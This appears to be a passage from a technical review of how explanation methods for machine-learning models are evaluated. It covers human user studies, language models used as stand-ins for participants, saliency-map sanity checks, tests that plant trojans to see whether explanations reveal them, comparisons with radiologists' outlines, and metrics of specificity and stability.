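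Hase and Bansal then checked whether participants were more accurate on the counterfactual items whose explanations they rated more highly. A rise in the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on the reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on the income data. These intervals are consistent with a modest relationship, but they don't support the common practice of judging an explanation only by asking people whether it is good.

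### Preferences and decisions

Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, measured only which explanations people preferred. They showed crowd workers an input, the model's output and two explanations from different methods, and asked which explanation was better. They collected 4,970 answers from 455 people about images, short texts, audio clips and heartbeat recordings.

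In three of the four areas, people clearly preferred a method that shows the most similar training examples. When it was one of the two options, they chose it 89.6% of the time for images, 84.8% for heartbeats and 70.9% for audio. For text they preferred LIME, choosing it 70.4% of the time, compared with 43.7% for similar examples and 25.8% for Anchors. The intervals are at most about 5 points either way, so these preferences are much better established than any of Hase and Bansal's effects.

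However, a preference for an explanation isn't evidence that it is true. Jeyakumar and colleagues warn that their results don't show any method to be superior. They give the example of a saliency method that may highlight the sky in a photograph of an aeroplane because the model relied on the sky, although people would rather see the aeroplane highlighted. People would then choose the less faithful explanation, which would also score higher for coherence.

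In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) asked 300 crowd workers to judge either whether a defendant would reoffend within two years or whether a person had a high income. A third of them worked alone, a third saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an anchor explaining it. Each person judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether their answer was correct.

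On the income data, people who saw the prediction, with or without the anchor, did better than people who saw neither. But the two groups that saw predictions did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.28). On the reoffending data, there were no significant differences among the three groups. Without the group that saw only predictions, the income results would have looked like good evidence that explanations help.

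The anchors didn't help people spot the model's mistakes either. Participants followed the model more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but explanations didn't change the size of that difference. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw predictions were more accurate than the model, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanation. The study tested only one explanation method, so it can't show how methods compare. But it shows that a method can be popular with researchers and do well on other measures without improving decisions.

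### Why the tests disagree

The three kinds of test differ in what counts as a right answer. Suppose the loan model approves an applicant who earns 50 and owes 10, but who would not repay the loan. In a prediction test, the right answer is "approve", because that is what the model does. In a decision test it is "refuse", because she would default. A preference test has no right answer. The rule list would be excellent for the prediction test, since it shows what the model does with every applicant. It could do harm in the decision test if it led a loan officer to trust the model, and in the preference test people could easily prefer the file of a similar customer.

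This may be why people in Jeyakumar's study liked LIME best for text, while in Hase and Bansal's study it made almost no difference to people's predictions about text. The comparison is loose, because Jeyakumar's study used tweets and crowd workers, while Hase and Bansal's used film reviews and students. Alufaisan and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that neither people's preference and trust nor their success at predicting a model's output reliably indicated how well they would make decisions with the model's help.

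The choice of task can also hide real differences. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave 173 crowd workers a model that classifies hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Participants guessed the model's output, then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence without changing what the review said about the stay. They saw the model's output change as they typed. Participants were shown explanations, in the form of highlighted words, in the training rounds but not in the test rounds.

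None of the explanations improved the guesses. For LIME, applied to the neural network BERT, the estimated effect was 0 points, with an interval from −5.5 to +5.4. This is a stronger negative result than Hase and Bansal's, because the interval is narrower and participants could try their own inputs.

On the editing task, by contrast, the methods produced different results. In the test rounds, participants who had trained without explanations switched BERT's output on 12.4% of reviews. Those who had trained with LIME switched it on 7.7%, which is not significantly different from the result without explanations. Those who had trained with a holistic explanation, which gave the weights and main cue words of a surrogate model, switched it on 31.6%.

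Editing is the closest of these tasks to what a refused applicant has to do, which is cross the decision boundary, so it is a natural way to test boundary highlighting with people. A person may learn a few changes that move the output without learning enough to predict it. For example, applicant B can use "owe 10 less" without knowing any of the other rules.

### Whether computed scores predict human results

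If a computed metric reliably predicted how well people would perform with an explanation, researchers could use the metric instead of testing people. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether metrics can do this for Shapley values, the family of attributions that includes SHAP. Five of the paper's seven authors work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company.

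They compared eight versions that differ in how they represent the absence of a feature. For instance, one sets a missing feature to zero, and another draws its value at random from the data. So that only this choice varied, they trained the same type of neural network to estimate each version and showed all the results in the same display, which contained the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short sentences derived from them. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five data sets on subjects such as credit, fraud and maternal health. For each case, they decided whether there was a risk, reported their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

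No version reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times those in reviews without an explanation, and none of these differences was significant. However, the odds of reporting higher confidence rose by 58% with the version that fills in missing features to fit the known ones, and by 55% with the version that compares the case with a counterfactual. Alufaisan and colleagues found no such rise when they added anchors to predictions, so the effect may depend on the type of explanation or the display. Where it occurs, it is a danger because people become more confident in decisions that are no better.

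The computed metrics did not predict the human ratings. One of the versions that participants found confusing had the best scores for sparsity and for giving different explanations on either side of the decision boundary. Across all cases, none of the metrics was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and sparser attributions were associated with lower confidence.

There are two reasons to be cautious about counting this result against succinctness and boundary highlighting. First, the display always showed four bars, however many features had large attributions. Sparser attributions therefore gave participants no less to read, so the study can't show whether shorter explanations are easier to use. Second, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues treat unearned confidence as a risk, so failing to predict confidence is an odd reason to mark a metric down. Accuracy would be the better outcome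 to predict, but no version changed accuracy, so there was hardly any effect for a metric to predict.

The study is still good evidence that a developer can't assume the version with the best sparsity score will be the clearest to the analysts who use it.

### Language models in place of participants

Some researchers now replace the participants with language models, mainly because controlled studies with people are difficult to scale up. One version of the idea uses a trained model as the reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines the value of an explanation as

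$$Sim = ACC(AM(D), Y') - ACC(AM_O(D), Y'),$$

where $AM$ is an "agent model" that learned from inputs with explanations, $AM_O$ is one that learned from inputs alone, and $ACC$ is the accuracy with which each predicts the outputs $Y'$ on the data $D$. This has the same form as Hase and Bansal's measure, the accuracy with explanations minus the accuracy without them.

Another version gives a general-purpose language model the instructions that a participant would get. *ConSim* (2025) does this with GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini models to evaluate concept-based explanations. The paper presents the results as an approximation that can justify later studies with people, not replace them. It cites De Bona and colleagues (2024), who found that conclusions from language models tend to agree with those from people. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes what is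 apparently the same work, in which seven language models repeated a user study of counterfactual and causal explanations and reproduced some of its conclusions. Nobody can tell in advance which conclusions will carry over, so this result is a weak basis for replacing people.

Direct comparisons between language models and people are less encouraging. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025), both judged explanations of a classifier for iris flowers. Both could tell good explanations from bad ones by subjective ratings. But the models' judgements differed significantly from people's on most measures, except on how understandable LIME and explanations by similar cases were. The paper concludes that language models are not yet ready to replace human judges.

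Better language models won't necessarily solve this. A stand-in has to make the same mistakes as a person, and a more capable model makes fewer of them. Hase and Bansal's students had trouble remembering 16 examples, but all 16 fit in a language model's prompt. The model may also be good enough at the task to predict a film-review classifier's output without using the explanation. The subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), "LLM Simulators Can Bypass Explanations", describes this problem.

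The safest design tests explanations with both human users and language models that stand in for them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests how well both groups predict a model's behavior before and after seeing explanations. A researcher with such data can check how closely the stand-ins match people on the same task before using them on a larger scale.

### Cost, realism and persuasion

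Testing with people costs more than running a toolkit. Arora's study cost about $4,000, which a bank could easily afford before choosing how to explain thousands of refusals. But a researcher comparing ten methods on 32 data sets could not afford to test them all this way. The more serious problem is that an affordable study is often too small to detect a useful gain, as Hase and Bansal's intervals show.

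The small size of studies would be less of a problem if researchers repeated them, but they rarely do. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, report on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany that aimed to design reusable experiments for this reason. Nava Tintarev, one of the speakers, noted that the field has few replications.

Realism is harder to achieve. The forward test depends heavily on memory, but a refused applicant can keep the letter and reread it. Arora and colleagues reduced the load on memory by following every two training examples with one test example. Explanations still didn't improve predictions, so forgetting can't be the only reason for the poor results. More fundamentally, people use explanations for different purposes, so the Dagstuhl report matches the measure to the use. For an auditor, it recommends measuring actual understanding of the system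 and leaves out the accuracy of joint decisions. For a developer repairing a model, it recommends comparing the repaired model's performance with and without explanations. No single test with people can replace these measures, so someone still has to choose a task, much as someone has to choose the weights in a scoring system. The choice of task is easier to defend because it can be based on what the explanation is for.

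The strongest objection is that people can be persuaded by false explanations. With LIME, participants in Arora's study made 67% of their first substitutions among the top fifth of highlighted words, a higher share than with any other method. Yet editing the words LIME highlighted lowered the model's confidence less than editing those highlighted by the other methods.

How much this matters depends on the test. False advice telling B to raise their income to 65 could do very well in a preference test and could make B more confident. In a prediction test, it would lead participants to expect an approval that the model doesn't give, but they would score lower only if the test included an applicant like B with an income of 65. When applicants have many features, a test with a few dozen items may not include one.

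The Dagstuhl report recommends measuring both how well people think they understand a model and how well they actually do, because the gap reveals false confidence. It also recommends checking that an explanation agrees with the model before showing it to anyone. Otherwise, a poor result could mean either that the explanation was false or that participants couldn't use a true one, and these problems need different remedies.

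## Checking explanations against known answers

Anyone who knows the loan model's rules can see that B would gain nothing by raising their income to 65. But nobody can state the rules of a neural network with millions of parameters, so an explanation of one can be specific, short, easy to picture and popular with users, and still be false without anyone noticing. This is the best argument for testing explanation methods first on models where researchers already know something a true explanation would reveal, as a laboratory checks a new balance with a known weight.

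Researchers have mostly run these checks on saliency maps. They scramble a model and see whether the map changes, plant a flaw and see whether the map reveals it, or compare the map with marks drawn by experts.

### Scrambling the model

Everything a neural network has learned is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If a researcher replaces the weights with random numbers, an explanation of the network's output should change a great deal. Suppose the lender sent every refused applicant the same letter, "Your income is too low for your debts." Replacing the model's thresholds of 40, 20 and 80 with random numbers wouldn't change the letter, so it can't be an explanation of the model. A's counterfactual would change with the thresholds.

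Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Make a saliency map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random. For Inception v3, a classifier of photographs, this takes 17 steps.
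4. At each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original, for example by correlating the ranks of the pixels.

In a companion test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network on them. It memorised the random labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images but only chance accuracy on new ones. If a method produces similar maps for this network and for one trained on the true labels, its maps can't be explaining how images relate to labels.

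The simplest method in the study, the gradient, shades each pixel by how much a small change to that pixel would change the output. Grad-CAM shades larger regions, based on the network's last image-processing layer. Both methods passed because their maps changed as random weights replaced the trained ones. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on its way back through the network, failed the first test because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map, also failed.

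For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. When they included the sign, which shows whether a pixel counted for or against the output, similarity fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. When they ignored the sign, the maps stayed similar, and a person could still make out the photographed bird in them. This is because the method multiplies its gradients by the pixel values, so the photograph's outlines appear in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

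Adebayo and colleagues also ran photographs through an edge detector, a standard program that marks outlines without using a model. The results closely resembled some of the saliency maps. A viewer who knows that the network answered "bird" and sees the outline of a bird can easily mistake the outline for an explanation of that answer.

Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model's weights. A program that used the weights to generate a random pattern would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies the test to a new image classifier, therefore claims too much when it treats a pass as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions.

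*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that failing isn't conclusive either, because the result depends on the images. If a photograph contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so their maps will look alike. The paper instead used images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network differed from those for a random one. Both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed this modified test, so it gave no reason to prefer either method.

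### Planting a flaw

A planted flaw is a more demanding test because it fixes what the explanation should contain. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans, hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong output, in a network that classifies photographs. Some trojans used a small picture as the trigger. For example, the researchers pasted a smiley face into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label of those images to "bullfrog". Others used a visual style, such as the texture of elephant skin. For the most realistic kind, they changed only the labels, so that the network learned, for example, to classify photographs containing a fork as cicadas.

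One study first tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a pasted trigger and compared each map with the trigger's true position. Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector, even though they were given images containing the trigger, which the user of a real model would rarely have.

They then tested nine methods that need no such images and instead construct pictures that push the network towards a chosen output. These pictures show what the network associates with a class, so they are closer to a holistic explanation than to an account of one case. For each method, 100 people looked at the pictures and tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, and people did not average above 50% with any single method. None of the methods worked for the style triggers. People had to find the flaw in this test, not predict the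 network's outputs as they would in a simulatability test.

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, removed people from the test altogether. They collected 24 abnormal versions of an image classifier and trained 12 normal ones that differed only in their random starting point. Then they made maps of the same 50 images with every model and calculated an anomaly score for each abnormal model:

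$$A = \frac{\text{average distance from its maps to the normal models' maps}}{\text{average distance between the normal models' maps}}$$

The distance is an automatic estimate of how different two pictures look to a person. A method detects an abnormal model if that model scores higher than every normal model.

Ten of the models had stark abnormalities, most of which also lowered their accuracy on ordinary images. The other 14 had subtler ones. Six had backdoors (another name for trojans), four were trained on images with the number of the correct class printed in the corner, three were trained without images of one of the classes, and one was trained on photographs with blurred faces. The table shows how many of each kind the methods detected. Caricatures, the only method in the table that isn't a feature attribution, produces an exaggerated picture of what one layer of the network responds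 to in an image.

| Method | Stark (10) | Backdoor (6) | Printed number (4) | Missing class or blurred faces (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Although Guided Backpropagation failed the scrambling test and Grad-CAM passed it, here Guided Backpropagation found six of the subtle flaws and Grad-CAM found four. The difference is small, but a method whose maps did not depend on the model could not have found any. This supports the view that the scrambling test can be too strict.

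The detection test is arguably unfair to explanations of single cases. Suppose someone secretly adds a rule to the loan model that approves anyone whose debt is exactly 13. The SHAP values, anchors and counterfactuals for A and B would stay the same and still be correct, because the new rule has nothing to do with A or B. Only the rule list would have to change. Similarly, a network with a backdoor may process 50 ordinary photographs just as a normal network does, and a faithful map of those photographs should then look normal.

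Denain and Steinhardt's second test is fairer because it includes images on which the abnormal model misbehaves. It uses 40 normal and 40 abnormal images and measures the probability that a random abnormal image gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. On the backdoors, the four attribution methods scored between 0.94 and 1. On the models with a missing class, only 2 of 33 results were above 0.7. Across all flaws and methods, including Caricatures at seven layers, 54% of results were between 0.4 and 0.6, indistinguishable from chance.

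Even an explanation that scores well here leaves work for the user. Under the secret rule, an applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 13 would get the loan. SHAP would give +0.82 to debt and −0.18 to income, which identifies the right feature but doesn't show that the number 13 is special.

### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

The main objection to these tests is that planted flaws may be much easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues raise this objection themselves, because planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong association. Their pasted pictures and styles changed the output on 82% to 100% of images, while the natural triggers, such as forks, did so on only 31% to 43%. A developer looking for an unknown flaw also has no list of eight options to choose from. Denain and Steinhardt made their tests easy on purpose, and for half of their backdoored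 models they altered 30% to 50% of the training data.

If the tests are easier than real work, passing them doesn't show that a method will find real flaws. Failing them should be more informative, and Denain and Steinhardt call a failure strong evidence that a method isn't sensitive enough to the flaw in question. Casper and colleagues doubt that failing their benchmark shows a tool to be worthless, because the results may depend on the 12 trojans and the wording of the survey. Both positions seem reasonable if a failure counts only against the use that the test imitates. For example, a map that misses a backdoor is a poor tool for an auditor but could still help a doctor with a single scan.

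Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Casper and colleagues call for similar work on language, and suggest reverse-engineering models as another task with a known answer. They cite Tracr, a 2023 tool by Lindner and colleagues that compiles a human-written program into a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A researcher can then compare a method's explanation of the network with the program. The program gives a far more complete answer than a planted flaw, which provides only one known fact about the model. But a compiled network is more orderly than a trained one, so a method that recovers the program may still fail on a real language model.

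Known answers are also easier to build for some criteria than for others. None of these tests measures whether an explanation shows the decision boundary, but researchers can test this using artificial data with a known boundary, such as invented flower measurements.

### Agreement with experts

Medical images seem to offer known answers without anyone having to plant them, because a radiologist can mark where the disease is. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested seven saliency methods on networks that detect ten findings in chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the right answer. A separate group of radiologists also outlined the findings, so that the study could compare the methods with human performance.

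The study used two measures. The first is the area two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together. The second is the hit rate, the share of X-rays on which the map's brightest pixel falls inside the radiologists' outline. Saporta and colleagues included only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding, so that wrong diagnoses would not count against the maps.

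Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. In the July 2022 version of the preprint, its overlap was on average 26.6% worse than that of the second group of radiologists (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%), and its hit rate was 29.4% worse (15.0% to 43.2%). It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists'. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its overlap was 56.1% better than theirs. Grad-CAM is unlikely to match one group of radiologists better than another group does unless radiologists disagree considerably, so the known answer is itself uncertain here.

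Coarse heat maps may explain part of the shortfall. The Decoder's *Clinical AI*, a news report on the study, mentions maps of 14 by 14 cells stretched over images of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. Each cell then covers roughly 143 by 143 pixels, too coarse to outline a small lesion.

The bigger problem is that the outlines show where the disease is, and the network may have based its diagnosis on something else. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, imagine a network that detects cancer from irrelevant artefacts in the scan. A map that falsely highlighted suspicious tissue would score better against a radiologist's outline than one that faithfully highlighted the artefacts. The false map could also persuade a doctor to trust the network for the wrong reason.

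Such a comparison measures plausibility, or "coherence" in the Co-12. Plausibility coincides with faithfulness only if the model uses the same evidence as the experts, and whether it does is usually what the doctor wants to learn from the map. The chest X-ray results on support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, show how much the two properties can differ. The network detected these devices almost perfectly, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but the map's brightest pixel was inside the outline on only 35.7% of X-rays. The maps may have been wrong, or the network may have recognised devices by something outside the outline.

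Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that when an explanation matches the radiologists' outlines poorly, they can't tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. This caveat appears in the preprint's abstract but not in the published version's (2022). *MedicalPatchNet* uses the same outlines to compare Grad-CAM with a self-explaining network. If a network's explanation is part of its calculation, a poor match is easier to attribute to the network.

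### The case against explanations added after training

Lobet and Chiaromonte want to stop adding explanations to finished models. They argue that LIME and SHAP are built on the assumption that a model contains a number for each feature's share in the output, which the methods then try to estimate. Most models contain no such numbers. When features are correlated, several sets of numbers can also fit the model's behaviour near one input equally well, and at most one set could match how the model actually produced its output. Lobet and Chiaromonte conclude that any explanation added to a finished model is a rationalisation.

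This is a good argument against reading attributions as descriptions of a model's internals. The loan model contains three thresholds and no "−0.28 for debt", and that figure changes with the reference. But the argument doesn't apply to every explanation added after training. "Debt 20: approve" describes only what the model does, and it is completely accurate.

Their alternative is a network that has to calculate its explanation before it can make a prediction. They call it a PiNet, and its output for an input $x$ is

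$$\hat{y} = a + \sum_i \pi_i(x)\, z_i,$$

where the $z_i$ are features that people can understand, such as pixels, and the $\pi_i(x)$ are weights that the network works out afresh for each input. The weights are the explanation. Since the prediction is just their weighted sum, they can't be a story made up afterwards, and Lobet and Chiaromonte call such an explanation "aligned". They judge it by four criteria, abbreviated to MARS: it should pick out relevant signals (meaningful), directly produce the prediction (aligned), not depend on irrelevant context (robust), and be enough to recover the prediction by itself (sufficient).

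One experiment tested PiNets on artificial images of squares, circles and triangles, in which the network had to report whether there was a triangle. The correct explanation was the triangles' pixels. An explanation map's score was the share of triangle pixels it highlighted multiplied by the share of other pixels it left dark. The experiment used 30 trained networks of each type and compared PiNets with Grad-CAM on ordinary networks.

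One type of PiNet classified the images very accurately, but its explanations scored close to chance. Its weights added up to the prediction, so they were perfectly aligned, but they formed a meaningless pattern. Changing the part of the network that produces the weights so that it preserved the image's layout solved this. The improved PiNets beat Grad-CAM on the raw maps, but they needed further refinements to match it when each method used its best brightness cut-off. Including 25 correct maps in the training data made the explanations nearly perfect. PiNets took about twice as long to train as ordinary networks.

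This comparison has the same weakness as the one using chest X-rays, because the correct pixels are the ones that matter for the task, and the network may not need all of them. If a network recognised triangles by a single corner, a map that accurately showed this would score poorly. Training on correct maps could likewise make the explanations more plausible without necessarily making them more accurate, although in a PiNet it also changes how the network makes its predictions.

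Aligned explanations can also mislead about the decision boundary. Suppose a PiNet version of the loan model approves any applicant with a score of at least 0. For B, it might start from 1 and calculate a weight of 0 for income and −0.05 for debt. The score is then $1 + 0 \times 60 - 0.05 \times 30 = -0.5$, so the network refuses the loan. This calculation is exactly how the network reached its decision, and B would reasonably conclude from it that earning more can't help. But at an income of 80, the network would calculate different weights and approve the loan.

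## Can specificity to one example be measured?

The lender's global importance ranking is the same for applicants A and B, so it has no example specificity, and almost any measure would correctly give it a zero. Finding a measure on which only good explanations score well is much harder, because each of the obvious candidates gives a top score to a useless explanation.

### Three measures and how to cheat them

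The simplest measure is the distance between the explanations of different inputs. Honegger's master's thesis, *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), made a version of this an axiom called separability, under which two different inputs can't have identical explanations. For example, if a model flags two card payments as fraud, the two explanations may contain the same features, but the weights must differ. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) restates the axiom formally, and *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) lists it among the criteria from earlier surveys.

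The distance between the SHAP values for A (−0.48 and +0.12) and B (−0.08 and −0.28) is 0.57, compared with 0 for the ranking. But if the lender gave each applicant two random numbers between −1 and 1, the average distance would be 1.04, so random numbers would look almost twice as specific as SHAP values.

Explanations by similar cases have the same problem. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) measures how much the examples in two explanations overlap, and treats low overlap as a sign that the explanations are specific. By that measure, a lender who showed each applicant three files picked at random from thousands would appear to give specific explanations, because the files would hardly overlap.

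Separability can also penalise correct explanations. Honegger makes an exception for two payments that differ only in the weather, which has no effect on the model. The exception needs to be wider. Both features matter in the loan model, but an applicant who earns 38 and owes 12 is in the same position as A and rightly gets the same SHAP values. This happens with 19% of all pairs of applicants in the assumed population.

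To deal with noise, one can run the method twice on the same input and subtract the difference between the runs:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[d(e(x), e(x'))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[d(e_1(x), e_2(x))\big].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are different inputs, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are two runs of the method, and $d$ is a distance. A method that outputs random numbers now scores 0, because two runs on the same input differ as much as two runs on different inputs.

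However, an arbitrary fixed code still scores very well. Suppose A's letter gives "reason 481" and B's gives "reason 220", where the numbers are just their application numbers. These reasons never vary between runs, and no two applicants share one.

Honegger has two more axioms. Identity requires repeated runs on the same input to give the same explanation, and stability requires similar inputs to have similar explanations. For classifiers, he tests stability by checking whether the explanations of inputs with the same output fall into one cluster. The lender could also pass this test by numbering refusals from 1 and approvals from 100,000. The code would then satisfy all three axioms, but applicants would learn nothing from it except the decision. Honegger acknowledges that the axioms are necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

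Codes of this kind can arise even when nobody intends to cheat. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that train one model to select the important features and another to predict the label from them. Because the two models are trained together, the selector can signal the label through its choice of features, for example by picking the first word of a review whenever the label is positive, whatever that word is. They proposed EVAL-X, which scores the selected features with a separately trained predictor that has not learned the code.

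EVAL-X can also fail to detect a code. The 2023 paper *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* describes explanations of film reviews built using only the model's predicted labels and statistics about which words go with which label. It reports that selections of just ten words reached an accuracy of 83.7%, high enough to avoid detection.

A matching test is harder to cheat. A reader sees A's explanation and the details of $k$ refused applicants, including A, and has to say which applicant the explanation belongs to. Guessing succeeds with probability $1/k$. All $k$ applicants must have been refused, because example specificity concerns differences between cases with the same output. Giving A's application number as the explanation wouldn't help, because the reader doesn't have the list of numbers.

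If a share $p$ of refused applicants fits the explanation, a reader who knows the loan model picks A from $k$ applicants with probability $(1-(1-p)^k)/(kp)$. The table gives this probability for $k = 10$, with A and nine other refused applicants chosen at random.

| Explanation given to A | Chance of picking A out of ten |
|---|---|
| Global importance ranking | 10% |
| Anchor: "Income below 40: refuse" | 16% |
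| SHAP: income −0.48, debt +0.12 | 38% |
| Counterfactual: "Income 40: approve" | 38% |
| Counterfactual: "Earn 2 more and we will approve" | Nearly 100% |
| "You earn 38 and owe 10" | Nearly 100% |

The last line only repeats A's application, but it does as well as the best explanation in the table. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* compares four ways of highlighting words to explain a linear model trained to classify film reviews. One of them, All Words, uses a similar trick by highlighting the entire review, and 100% of its explanations were unique. For Anchors the figure was 44%. First Word, which highlights the first word of every review and ignores the model, reached 39%, so uniqueness hardly distinguished it from a real method.

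### Specific details have to matter

These measures don't check whether the specific details are true of the model and affect its output. That check is easy for the loan model. "You owe 10" is specific to A but irrelevant to the refusal, whereas "Earn 2 more" passes both the matching test and this check. Scrambling the model would also show that "You earn 38 and owe 10" doesn't depend on the model, since the sentence would stay the same.

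Checking one feature at a time isn't always enough. An applicant who earns 30 and owes 30 would get the loan by earning 40 and owing 20, but not by making only one of these changes. A check therefore has to cover combinations of features. Turner's credit data has 48 features, which form 1,128 pairs and about 281 trillion combinations of all sizes, so in practice one can test only a sample.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) suggests another check, an automated form of the simulatability test that scores explanations by the predictions they support. An application number or a copy of the application would fail. But the rule list would score perfectly despite being the same for everyone, so this check can only supplement a measure of specificity.

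Very specific explanations are also harder to check from a sample. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* defines consistency as the probability that two inputs with the same explanation have the same output. Estimating it requires some explanations to occur more than once. If every explanation is different, no finite sample can distinguish a perfectly consistent method from one whose consistency is 0.5. The authors prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent, yet their estimates for it on six data sets were between 0 and 0.03, because the exact values almost never recurred. Rounding the values to one decimal place, which makes the explanations less specific, raised the estimate to 0.95 on a census data set but left it at 0 on a chess data set.

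The same paper shows how little an anchor may gain from being more specific. A model predicted that a 38-year-old farm worker earned at most $50,000. With a precision threshold of 0.5, Anchors gave the same anchor to 2,364 people, including him. With a threshold of 0.95, only 53 people received his anchor. Yet the share of people covered by the anchor who had the same prediction rose only from 95% to 98%. One of the three conditions in the stricter anchor was an upper limit on "fnlwgt", the number of people a census record represents. The model may use this number, but it's hard to see what the farm worker could learn from it.

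### The conflict with stability

Stability is a reasonable requirement, since few people would trust an explanation that changed completely when their income rose by a pound. For models that predict a number, such as a house price, Honegger measures stability by ranking the other inputs by their distance from a given input, ranking their explanations by their distance from that input's explanation, and correlating the two rankings. Stability is compatible with separability as long as small differences between inputs produce small differences between explanations.

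However, a model's behaviour can change abruptly between similar inputs. Suppose one applicant earns 39 and another earns 41, both owe 30, and the model refuses both. SHAP gives −0.28 to income and −0.08 to debt for the first applicant, and −0.08 to income and −0.28 to debt for the second. This difference would lower SHAP's stability score, but it is correct, because the second applicant can get the loan by reducing the debt to 20 and the first can't. Making the explanations more alike would hide the most useful difference between the applicants.

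Smoothing an explanation can have this effect. Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025) studied it in image classifiers in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*. They define stability as giving consistent explanations that don't depend on anything irrelevant to how the model makes its predictions, and sensitivity as the ability to give different explanations for different outputs. Both properties concern a single image. For example, a sensitive method highlights different pixels for "cockatoo" and for "paddle" in the same photograph.

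To measure them, Maeß and colleagues build a matrix with one column for each class. The column contains the attributions of all the pixels for that class, scaled to add up to 1. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the matrix into independent patterns with strengths $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_K$. Stability is $1/\sigma_1$, because a large $\sigma_1$ allows noise to grow. Sensitivity is the combined strength of all the patterns, and the overall score is the product of the two:

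$$SSM = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2}}{\sigma_1}.$$

If only one pattern has nonzero strength, the maps for all the classes differ only by a scale factor, and the score is at its minimum of 1.

They tested this on 100 photographs with VGG16, a network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object, and on 100 handwritten digits with a smaller network. One of the methods was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. LRP has a setting, $\gamma$, that gives extra weight to positive contributions. Maeß and colleagues prove that each layer can magnify the explanation by at most

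$$1 + \frac{2c}{1 - c + \gamma},$$

where $c$ is the highest ratio of negative to positive input for any neuron in the layer. If $c$ is 0.9, the limit falls from 19 at $\gamma = 0$ to 5.5 at $\gamma = 0.3$, and the limits for successive layers multiply.

The experimental results were consistent with this. At $\gamma = 0.005$, the maps were noisy but differed between classes. At $\gamma = 0.3$, they were clean but differed much less between classes. The overall score was highest at $\gamma = 0.04$ for both networks. With SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image, adding more noise to the copies similarly increased stability but reduced sensitivity.

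Different settings scored best on other metrics. On the photographs, LRP scored best at $\gamma = 0.3$ on both entropy and pixel-flipping, which removes the most relevant pixels and tracks the fall in the output. Maeß and colleagues use this same value to illustrate too much smoothing. A developer who tuned LRP with either metric could therefore lose sensitivity without noticing.

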